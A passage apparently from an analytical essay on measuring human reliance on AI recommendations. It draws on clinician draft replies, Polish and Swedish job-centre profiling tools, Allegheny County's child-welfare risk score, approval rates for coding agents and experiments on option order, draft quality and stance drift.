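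With a minimal prompt, small models that a hospital could run on its own computers proposed treatment plans in 82 percent of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 19 percent of their replies. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2 percent of these drafts and 36 percent of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft said the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

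That physician disagreed with the draft enough to discard its advice, but a clinician could also accept a draft that says something she wouldn't have written. In the permit example, the official would have set the limit at $5,000, but she signed off on $6,000 because changing it wasn't worth the trouble. Researchers can't detect this from the Stanford and Wisconsin logs, because the logs don't record what the same doctors would have written alone.

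*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to filling this gap. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered simulated messages from cancer patients as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160.

Two other physicians helped sort the medical content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently. The edited replies were statistically indistinguishable in content from the drafts, and clearly different from the replies the doctors had written unaided. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, and more likely to educate patients and suggest ways to look after themselves. The doctors also agreed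 with one another more when they used the drafts. Their score rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using it to express their own. I think that is the most natural reading, though another is possible.

A busy doctor who writes a 34-word reply leaves out a lot that they would agree with if somebody else typed it, so the doctors may already have supported some of the added advice. The missing instructions for patients to come in are harder to explain this way. The study also required the doctors to work from the draft, whereas clinicians in the live pilots could ignore it and usually did.

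What a draft tends to recommend depends on the system and its instructions. In a UC San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, some physicians complained that the drafts focused too much on recommending appointments, which is almost the opposite of the pattern in Boston.

An unedited draft doesn't prove that the doctor agreed with it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent sent the flawed drafts unedited. One draft treated a child's signs of a dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught the error. An edit log would record the drafts sent unedited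 as fully accepted, although presumably none of these physicians would have chosen to tell the parents that their child had a stomach bug.

### Drafts that nobody used

The use rates can miss AI influence because they all count a reply typed into an empty box as free of it. The software in Groningen showed physicians the draft next to the patient's message before they chose how to start. A physician could take the draft's advice but dislike its style and write the reply herself. The log would then record an unused draft and little shared wording, even though the advice came from the AI system.

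Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print one draft beside the reply that a physician sent. A patient who had recently had norovirus asked about a stool test. The draft said that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The physician opened with sympathy, agreed about the three weeks, advised waiting four weeks before the test, and added that a high result might call for further cultures. The reply shares few words with the draft but gives similar advice. The two texts don't show whether the physician already knew that the patient should wait, or took the idea from the draft and added a week to be safe.

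In Groningen, physicians who chose an empty box typically did so 34 seconds after they last opened the message, compared with 53 seconds for those who kept a substantial part of the draft. The shorter time may mean that some of the first group skipped the draft altogether, but 34 seconds is long enough to read 50 words, and the log doesn't record what they were looking at.

A better test is to compare clinicians who have access to drafts with clinicians who don't. The San Diego study did this with 10,679 replies. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), physicians with access spent longer reading and wrote significantly longer replies. In the example replies, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantially edited the rest. Access to drafts can therefore change what doctors send, but the study compared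 the length of replies, not their medical advice, and it didn't distinguish replies that started from a draft from those written from scratch.

Stanford's records could support a sharper comparison. Clinicians there sent 3,223 replies without a draft. Most of those messages were unusual in some way, such as being in another language, but 627 lacked a draft because of technical problems like insufficient computing power. Some of these failures were probably close to random, although others happened because a message and its attached records were too long for the model. Researchers could begin to estimate how much influence unused drafts had by comparing the advice in those 627 replies with the advice in replies that clinicians wrote from scratch after seeing a draft.

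## How often staff accept or override a system's recommendation

Some systems give staff a recommendation instead of a draft, such as a category for a jobseeker or a warning flag on a phone call. The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff replace with their own decisions. An agency can calculate this rate without comparing texts, as Poland's labour ministry did soon after introducing one of these systems. Override rates are the closest thing to an official statistic on whether decisions come from people or software. Most of the evidence comes from single deployments of scoring tools, which are much simpler than today's language models.

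### Three profiles for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, every public job centre in Poland had to use a computer tool that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", as *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The shares below come from *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a German internet research institute.

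| Profile | Estimated chance of finding work | Share of the unemployed | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | 2% | Mainly job placement, with other help in justified cases |
| II | Average | 65% | The widest range of programmes |
| III | Lowest | 33% | Almost none of the regular programmes |

The tool had 24 questions. The software filled in eight from existing records, such as the person's age and education, and a job counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. Each answer was worth between zero and eight points, and the total determined which profile the software proposed. The counsellor could then accept or change that profile, but the unemployed person had no right to appeal.

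One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. The counsellor had to choose from 22 preset answers, including poor health, a lack of experience and too much competition. Homelessness and a criminal record weren't on the list, although counsellors kept hearing about both. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the preset answers from applicants, because it feared they would lie to get a better profile.

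### Where the 99.4 percent comes from

Staff accepted the proposed profile in 99.4 percent of cases during the system's first half-year. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Are the algorithms misleading?), trace this figure to ministry data for that period, when about half of the staff didn't change a single profile and in nearly a third of job centres nobody did. They think corrections probably became more common later. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, cite the 99.4 percent figure as evidence that the system ran almost automatically, even when counsellors knew a profile was wrong. They don't give its dates, so a reader could easily take it for the rate over all five years.

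Accepting a profile took no extra work, but counsellors who changed one had to type a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change. The ministry could see and check these changes. Counsellors had little time to make changes, with an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

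Some counsellors also had reasons to like the result. One called the third profile "a big plus" because she no longer had to look after the people in it and could spend her time on those she thought she could help. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research on why people rely too heavily on automated systems focused on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organization, professional norms and technology all affected how well staff could oversee the Polish system.

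A 2019 survey gives some idea of how often staff accepted results they disagreed with. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska asked one randomly chosen worker at each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong:

| How often they corrected it | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

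A third of the staff therefore usually or always left a profile in place when they thought it was wrong. But most said they usually or always corrected it, which is hard to reconcile with an override rate of 0.6 percent. If staff corrected 60 percent of the profiles they thought were wrong, and those corrections made up 0.6 percent of all profiles, then they thought only 1 percent of profiles were wrong. This is only a rough check, because the survey relied on self-reports and took place five years after the ministry's count.

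Staff rarely objected, even though Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the tool was poor. They found that the data on the unemployed were unreliable and that the tool's designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions they made in advance instead of to the results of their analysis. Staff may have had too little time to notice bad profiles, and they may also have prevented some by choosing different answers.

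### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors had a lot of influence over the score before the software calculated it. They told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about three ways of handling cases where homelessness made it hard for someone to find work but wasn't one of the listed answers. Some ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" if the person's only problem was having no address. Others asked further questions until they found a listed problem that also applied, such as poor health. The third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the automated score.

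Other answers didn't fit the form because they were conditional. Someone might be willing to move abroad only for a high enough salary, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as willing. Counsellors could also skip a question if they thought they already knew the answer.

HIIG's article reports that some clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and a third group adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) similarly found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

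Suppose a counsellor thinks a woman should be in profile II so that she can apply for a training course. He records her as willing to commute for two hours, although she said it would depend on the pay. The software proposes profile II and he accepts it. The ministry's statistics count this as a case of him following the software, although he had chosen the profile before the software proposed it.

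These studies show that staff steered some results, but not how many. A log of every change to the answers, with the profile the software would have proposed at each point, could have provided an estimate. The same problem arises with language models. If an official tries five versions of a prompt before she gets a recommendation she likes and accepts, her acceptance rate is 100 percent if the office counts only the last recommendation and 20 percent if it counts all five.

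Accepting a profile also didn't settle who got help, because job centres had too little money for everyone who qualified. One manager told staff to use the exception for profile I to offer training to the most motivated people, who were likely to find jobs and improve the office's results. Those results affected staff bonuses. An office can therefore accept nearly all of a system's categories and still use other criteria to decide who gets help.

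### When hotline staff saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns government records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation if the score for the child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

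Staff investigated only 66 percent of the cases the tool flagged and overrode the rest. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also tested whether they overrode the right ones. A software fault had fed incorrect data into the tool, so the researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff overrode 43 percent of the mistaken flags, compared with 34 percent of all flags.

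Staff were even better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have been responding to real problems, since social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, but in only 15 percent of the others in that range.

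A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. Even with correct data, the model could be wrong about a family, and staff had to consider things it didn't measure, such as what the caller had said. Some of the families flagged by mistake may therefore have needed an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught errors in the score partly because they could still look up the underlying records, which were often correct when the score wasn't. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It isn't known whether people hired afterwards would catch as many errors, and the study's data end in 2017.

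The study also includes a record of what staff did before they had any recommendations, which most acceptance rates lack. Staff had already been investigating 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for a flag. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71 percent of such cases. This is higher than 66 percent because it leaves out the mistaken flags and includes cases that should have had a flag but didn't. Reporting only the 71 percent would make the tool look very influential, but the rate rose by 13 percentage points, and staff would probably have investigated most of these families anyway.

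### When caseworkers did worse than the algorithm

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to predict who will find work without help. It recommends that people with good prospects search for a job independently and that the others join a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studies 130,705 decisions about people who became unemployed in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which of the 892 caseworkers they would get, so each caseworker saw a similar mix of people. This makes it possible to estimate the effect of overriding the algorithm more often.

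Caseworkers overrode 13.5 percent of the algorithm's recommendations overall. They changed 9.3 percent of those for independent search but 53.7 percent of those for a programme. The overall rate is low because the algorithm recommended independent search to about nine people in ten.

Rambjer had to partly infer even these overrides, because no single field in the records contained the caseworker's decision. If someone didn't start a programme within three months, Rambjer generally counted this as a decision for independent search. A caseworker who agreed with the algorithm that a person needed intensive support could therefore be counted as overriding it if the programme started late.

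Going from no deviations to the average rate of deviation lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. The estimated effect after 12 months was smaller and not statistically significant. Rambjer also tested how well caseworkers identified people who would find a job on their own, and only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm itself predicted only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and the agency updated it in 2023 because it performed poorly.

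Some of the overrides made good sense, though. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, one of the programmes. Rambjer compared the people they sent to search independently with the average jobseeker:

| Caseworker's reason | Share in full-time work within six months, compared with average |
|---|---|
| The person already had some work or would soon start a job | 23.5 points higher |
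| The person seemed likely to find work | 6.8 points higher |
| The person declined the programme | 32 points lower |

In the first group, caseworkers often had information that wasn't available to the algorithm. In the last group, they may have put the person's wishes ahead of the agency's goal. Both kinds of override look the same in an override rate, so the reasons are worth recording even if staff dislike entering them.

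Whether the caseworkers did worse overall also depends on what the agency wants. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than their real job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of Swedish-born people to programmes. Rambjer counts this as an improvement in fairness, but employment fell among the Swedish-born and didn't measurably change among immigrants. Twelve months may also be too short to see the full benefit of some programmes.

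The three agencies had very different acceptance rates, and the rates give little indication of how good the decisions were:

| Agency | Recommendations that staff followed | What an override required | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres, first half-year | 99.4% | A written justification that the ministry could check | The scoring method was unsound |
| Allegheny County hotline, "mandatory" flags | 66% | A supervisor's approval | Staff were more likely to reject mistaken flags |
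| Swedish employment service | 86.5% | A reason or a committee's approval for some changes | Deviations lowered employment in the short run |

If a regulator had ordered all three agencies to double their override rates, the Polish centres might have caught more mistakes, while the Swedish service might have put more people in the wrong place. The comparison is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues judged staff mainly against corrected scores, whereas Rambjer looked at whether people found jobs. The Allegheny study therefore doesn't establish that overrides made children safer, but it counts against the idea that any extra step stops people from objecting. Hotline staff still rejected a third of the flags, even though needing a supervisor's approval seems like a bigger obstacle than having to type a sentence.

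### Approval without anyone looking

In software development, "accepted" means something different. A coding assistant suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and she presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Ignoring it takes no effort, so an acceptance rate of, say, 30 percent could be healthy. That rate couldn't sensibly be compared with Poland's 99.4 percent, because there accepting was the choice that took no effort. Acceptance is also less final in code, since the programmer can delete the lines a minute later. Accepted suggestions also vary in size, from one word to an entire function.

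AI agents make the term harder to interpret. An agent that works on a program can edit files, run tests and install other software. It may ask the user before each action, but she can also approve a whole class of actions in advance or switch off the requests altogether. In this invented example, a programmer widens her advance approval between the first month and the second:

| | First month | Second month |
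|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent proposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actions her general rule allowed without asking | 900 | 980 |
| Actions she had to decide on | 100 | 20 |
| Actions she approved individually | 95 | 15 |
| Approvals ÷ requests she saw | 95% | 75% |
| All permitted actions ÷ all proposed actions | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Individual approvals ÷ all proposed actions | 9.5% | 1.5% |

The first percentage suggests that she has become much more critical of the agent, while the second suggests that nothing has changed. Only the last one shows that she now looks at far fewer of its actions before they happen. A company that publishes an acceptance rate for agents should therefore count automatic approvals separately. A label marking the finished code as AI-written would be the same in both months.

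A developer who automatically approves an AI system's actions may still keep control by reading and testing the finished program carefully before customers get it. This could be a better safeguard than approving each action without paying attention. In that case, the decision worth counting is whether she adopts the finished program. But a final review comes too late for actions she can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending an email.

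The Polish system had some features of automatic approval, even though every case had a counsellor. The proposed profile stood unless the counsellor objected, and the ministry's count did not distinguish counsellors who had considered the profile from those who had let it stand without considering it.

### What would make an acceptance rate informative

The most important missing number is usually the system's error rate. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 100, so each has an acceptance rate of 90 percent. Assume that whenever they override a wrong recommendation, they replace it with a right one.

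| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Office A catches every mistake. Office B's overrides are no more accurate than random ones, and they reject 90 good recommendations. Office C's staff have good judgment, since every override is correct, but they catch only a third of a bad system's mistakes.

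The override rate does set a limit on how much staff can have corrected:

Share of wrong recommendations adopted (out of all recommendations) ≥ error rate − override rate

If 10 percent of the Polish tool's proposals had been wrong, an override rate of 0.6 percent would mean that at least 9.4 percent of people received a wrong profile, however good the counsellors' judgment was. This figure includes only errors that remained after counsellors had entered the answers, since they could have prevented others by steering the answers.

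An error rate has to measure how often the decisions are wrong, which is hard to establish. The Swedish algorithm's 68 percent accuracy is for predicting who would find work. Someone can be very likely to stay unemployed and still gain nothing from a programme, so a correct prediction can lead to a useless recommendation. To estimate the error rate, an agency could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's advice, but they make mistakes too. It could also compare decisions with later outcomes, but that takes months.

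The effort an override takes also matters, though making it as easy as possible isn't always best. Having to write a justification discouraged counsellors in Poland from correcting results. Rambjer suggests that a similar requirement in Sweden may have made caseworkers more careful about the changes they made. An agency could separate these effects by asking for a short reason in a random half of cases, whether staff accept or reject the recommendation. If overrides rise in that half, the extra work of objecting was probably discouraging staff in the other half. The agency would still have to check whether the additional overrides were good.

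Review time is easy to misread. Poland's 5.2 minutes covered the whole interview, including the questions, so staff must have spent much less time considering the proposed profile. A quick approval can also be reasonable if the case is simple or the person has seen hundreds like it. It is more worrying if staff approve recommendations that later prove wrong as quickly as those that prove right, because this suggests that nothing about the wrong ones made them look more closely.

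## Experiments on option order, draft quality and memory of origin

A high acceptance rate in a real office can have several causes, which usually occur together. The option at the top of a list may also be the best one, and staff may leave a draft alone because it is good or because changing it is a nuisance. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one feature of the options and keeping the rest the same. Most of the experiments below are analogues, in which people choose songs, posters or quiz answers, or edit descriptions of videos. None of them involves a decision that binds an organization.

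### What shuffling does

Suppose an AI system gives the permit official lists of four options and always puts the best one first. If she reads all four and picks the best, she adopts the first option every time. She does the same if she never reads past the first line. If somebody shuffles the lists before she sees them, these two ways of choosing give very different results:

| How the official chooses | First-option rate in the AI system's order | First-option rate in random order |
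|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | 100% | 25% |
| Always the top option | 100% | 100% |
| The top option in 40% of cases, the best option in the rest | 100% | 55% |

In the last row, habit accounts for 40 points. In the other 60 percent of cases she looks for the best option, which is on top a quarter of the time, and that adds 15 points. An analyst who has only the rate from shuffled lists of *n* options can run the calculation backwards:

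Share of choices that position determined = (first-option rate − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)

For the 55 percent above, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 40 percent. The formula treats every choice as either pure habit or pure judgment. People may also weigh the options while slightly favoring the top one, so the result is a rough measure of how much position matters.

The director in the earlier example adopted an option from the list in 90 cases, and in 75 of them (83 percent) she took the top one. If the AI system chose the order, position may have determined none of those choices or nearly all of them. If the order was random, 83 percent would mean that position determined about 78 percent of them.

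Studies that don't vary the order of the options have this problem even when they collect a lot of data. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Italian physicians rated how far they agreed with three diagnoses that ChatGPT had proposed. The average rating was 4.07 for the diagnosis listed first, 1.82 for the second and 2.57 for the third. The first diagnosis was also the correct one, so the physicians may have ignored the order. They rated the third diagnosis higher than the second, so order alone doesn't explain their ratings.

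*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found a similar slope on a platform for short-term jobs. The chance that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between positions 1 and 16. The platform hadn't randomized the ranking, and the paper says the drop combines the effect of position with differences between the items at each rank.

### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

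The clearest evidence that an option's position affects people's choices comes from an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. On their website, Music Lab, people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw the titles in a single column in random order, without any information about others' choices.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used these data to count how often people picked a song from each of the 48 positions. People strongly favoured the top of the list, whereas each position would have received about 2 percent of the choices if position made no difference. They plot this effect but don't summarise it as a single number. It was much stronger than in most of the 13 language models given a similar task. They suggest that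 people have too little patience or attention to consider all 48 titles. The average participant listened to fewer than four songs.

People in Music Lab made two choices, whether to listen to a song and whether to download it afterwards. The chance of a download is therefore:

Chance of a download = chance of listening × chance of downloading after listening

*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses this structure in a mathematical model of the site. Each position has a "visibility", which affects only the chance that someone listens. Each song has an appeal, based on its title and band, and a quality, which is the chance that a listener downloads it. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) found in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* that information about other people's downloads also influenced only which songs people sampled, not whether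 they then downloaded them.

In the permit office, too, an option at the bottom of a list may lose because the official read it and disliked it or because she never got that far, and the log doesn't show which. She can easily read all of four options, so the effect of position is probably weaker than with 48 songs. It may be no weaker when an AI system produces forty options in a minute.

Order can also turn a few early choices into a lasting pattern. In another part of Music Lab, the site ranked songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Hashemi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a song's later share of downloads:

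| What participants saw | Correlation with the choices of the first 30 participants | Correlation with choices by people who saw no download counts |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts, songs in a shuffled grid | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Download counts, most downloaded songs at the top | 0.72 | 0.56 |

When popular songs went to the top, the first 30 visitors' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to people who chose independently. The two versions also differed in layout, so ranking may not explain the whole change. People partly corrected for the early choices. In 15 of 16 groups, the songs' popularity moved closer to the independent ranking during the second half.

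An AI system that ranks options by how often staff adopted them could start a similar loop. A first-option acceptance rate of 80 percent might then result from what a few people happened to choose in the first month. Shuffling some of the lists would help reveal this.

### Choosing among AI outputs

Researchers have also shuffled texts written by AI, though usually only two at a time. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses data in which people compared two AI responses shown in random order. People preferred the second response almost exactly half the time, so position had no overall effect. Two responses are easier to review in full than 48 songs. Nobody appears to have published the same test for short lists of AI-drafted policies, which would fall between these two cases in difficulty.

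Language models gave less balanced judgments on the same data. All three models in the study chose the second response more often than the first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 percent of the time. If an office asks one model to write twenty options and another to shortlist four, the order of the options can affect the shortlist before any person sees it.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found the opposite preference in AI shopping agents, which chose the first product in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials. This rose to about 65 percent when sales messages had little effect on the agent. If people behave the same way, position will matter most when the options are about equally good, which is where it does the least harm. The paper also warns that each product's overall share can hide a preference for position. If the order of two products alternates, an agent that always picks the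 first will choose each product half the time and look indifferent. An office that shuffles its lists therefore has to log the position of the adopted option as well as its content.

Shuffling options removes only the effect of position. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026), the mix of options also influenced what people chose. Fifty people looked at grids of eight posters in random positions and picked the one they liked most. In the varied sets, the posters ranged from very sparse to very busy, with two in the middle of the range. People chose one of those two 56 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

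In sets of similar posters, people picked the two middle designs only 34 percent of the time. Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety pushes people towards the centre. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the similar sets contained two more central posters that didn't count towards the 34 percent. Chen and Jiao also made the posters by hand to control how much the designs varied, so the study imitates an AI image generator without using one. People's preference for the middle posters in the varied sets doesn't depend on the comparison, but those posters may simply have been nicer.

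People who chose a central poster gave about the same reasons as everyone else. For instance, 46 percent said it was more attractive, compared with 43 percent of those who chose another poster. They didn't seem to notice any influence the set may have had on their choice.

Suppose the permit official sees limits of $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000 for self-certification. The $10,000 limit looks moderate in this list, but it would look extreme next to $3,000 and $5,000. If she picks it every time from shuffled lists, she will pick the first option a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, even though the other two options led her to the choice.

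The order in which people see AI and human material can also matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary and a set of user reviews before rating a product. The summary influenced their attitudes and intention to buy more when it came first, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This gives some support to Boudreaux's habit of writing down his own ideas before asking a model, though reading other people's reviews is not the same as thinking for oneself. An office could at least have staff read residents' comments before they open the AI system's list.

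### Better drafts need fewer changes

Draft quality affects retention, just as the merit of the top option affects the first-option rate. Do and colleagues tested this with 30 people who had never written audio descriptions for blind viewers. Each participant received $150 and worked on five videos of about two minutes each, writing one description from scratch and editing AI drafts for the other four.

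Two of those drafts came from a model given only the instruction "describe the scene". The other two came from a system that also received professional guidelines, the video's dialogue and its own descriptions of earlier scenes. A professional describer reviewed samples and thought editors could correct the better drafts in place. For one of the weaker drafts, she expected them to delete everything and start again.

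| | From scratch | Weaker drafts | Better drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share credited to AI | | 67% | 93% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Deletions per session | | 11.3 | 1.1 |
| Text edits per session | | 5.6 | 2.4 |

The 93 percent measures more than how many of the words people kept. Text makes up 45 percent of the score, and the timing of each description another 45 percent. The rest depends on whether the video pauses for the narration and on whose voice reads it, and all the participants used the AI voice. The 67 percent averages uneven results, since almost two-thirds of all deletions from the weaker drafts came from a single video about neurons, for which the model had written 63 separate descriptions in two minutes.

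Across all editing sessions, the share credited to the human correlated at 0.71 with the time the person spent. Part of this correlation comes from combining two kinds of draft, since the weaker ones needed more changes and more time. The correlation was 0.63 among the weaker drafts alone and 0.59 among the better ones. Plain Levenshtein distance correlated with time almost as strongly as the full score did, at 0.68 across all sessions. Neither measures how well people checked the draft.

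Retention would rise with better drafts even if reviewers were exactly as careful as before. Suppose a reviewer replaces some of the flawed sentences in a draft and leaves all the sound ones alone. Then:

Retention = 1 − (share of sentences that are flawed × share of those flaws that she fixes)

| | Weak draft (30% of sentences flawed) | Good draft (5% flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (fixes 80% of flaws) | 76% retained | 96% retained |
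| Careless reviewer (fixes 20% of flaws) | 94% retained | 99% retained |

If an office with careful staff buys a better model, its retention rises from 76 to 96 percent, which a critic could easily mistake for growing deference to AI. An office where careless staff work from weak drafts has a similar retention, 94 percent, but its final texts have 24 flawed sentences in every hundred, compared with one in the careful office. Nobody can distinguish the two offices by their retention without separately measuring the quality of the drafts.

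Do and colleagues didn't establish that their participants were equally careful with both kinds of draft. People spent less than half as long on the better drafts, but they also had less to fix. Specific mistakes give a better idea of how well they checked. One of the better drafts told viewers to turn the origami paper by 45 degrees when the video showed 90 degrees, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and two of 15 editors changed that sentence.

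Something missing from the draft gave a more surprising result. A cooking video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts left it out:

| Starting point | People who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Weaker draft | 1 of 6 |

People who edited the weaker draft made far more changes, but they were the least likely to add the missing ingredient. Do and colleagues suggest that the other corrections took up their attention. The numbers are small and come from one instruction in one video, but this is a rare direct test of what happens when an AI draft leaves something out, and people who had no draft did best. The permit official has a similar problem if her list leaves out borrowing reviewers from the next county. She may be less likely to think of it if she is busy repairing the four options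 on the list.

Editors sometimes kept the draft's framing while improving the details. One participant noticed that the weaker draft of a scene from the Disney film *Tangled* didn't mention that Rapunzel was hiding, and added that detail. The new sentence still called her "the woman", as the draft had.

The quality of a shortlist affects people's answers in a similar way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent. They improved mostly by adopting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were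 wrong.

One way to measure care separately from draft quality is to plant known flaws. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decide which of eight AI writing suggestions to adopt, and four of the eight are flawed on purpose. A student who accepts all eight has an acceptance rate of 100 percent, while one who accepts only the four sound ones has a rate of 50 percent. This difference reflects their judgment. An office could do this in training exercises, where nobody will act on the flawed options.

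### When a draft changes the position

An official may also bring her own view to an AI system and get back a text that expresses a different one. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models preserve a position. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that stance, then read the argument without seeing the original instruction and judged which of the five stances it expressed.

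Liu and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions. With the standard instructions, none of the nine models recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time. Random guessing would get 20 percent. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, averaged 59 percent, with large differences between the stances:

| Original stance | How often GPT-5.4 recovered it |
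|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Strong views nearly always survived, while mild ones rarely did. Liu and colleagues found three main kinds of drift: mild views became strong, neutral texts became one-sided, and some positions reversed. In one example, a model started from agreement that "the use of AI should be abandoned" and ended with disagreement.

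GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 77.5 percent, when it had more time to reason and was told to check its work against the stance. Exaggeration was still the most common problem, affecting about 12 percent of all messages, or roughly 30 percent of those that started from a mild view.

The measure is strict, since a shift from "Agree" to "Agree strongly" counts as much as a complete reversal. The line between "Agree" and "Agree strongly" is also blurry, and a passage that argues for only one side will naturally sound convinced. Some of the drift may come from the model that reads the text rather than the one that writes it. Liu and colleagues compared the model's readings with human ones on a single proposition, and the results suggest that both writing and reading contribute. The experiment also leaves out the person who would normally read the draft and tone it down.

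Suppose the permit official mildly favours self-certification and asks an AI system to write the case for it. The draft presents self-certification as urgent and the objections as minor, and she signs it unchanged. Because she supplied the option, the decision doesn't count towards the AI-origin share, yet the city council reads a much stronger recommendation than she would have written. The edit distance is zero, which could mean that the draft expressed her view perfectly or that she didn't notice it overstated her view. To detect the overstatement, the office would need to record how strongly she favoured the idea before she saw the draft.

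She may also come to hold the stronger view herself. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views. The signed text would then match what she believes, so asking her afterwards whether she agrees with it would not reveal any influence.

### Who had the idea?

A more basic problem with asking people where their ideas came from is that they forget. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

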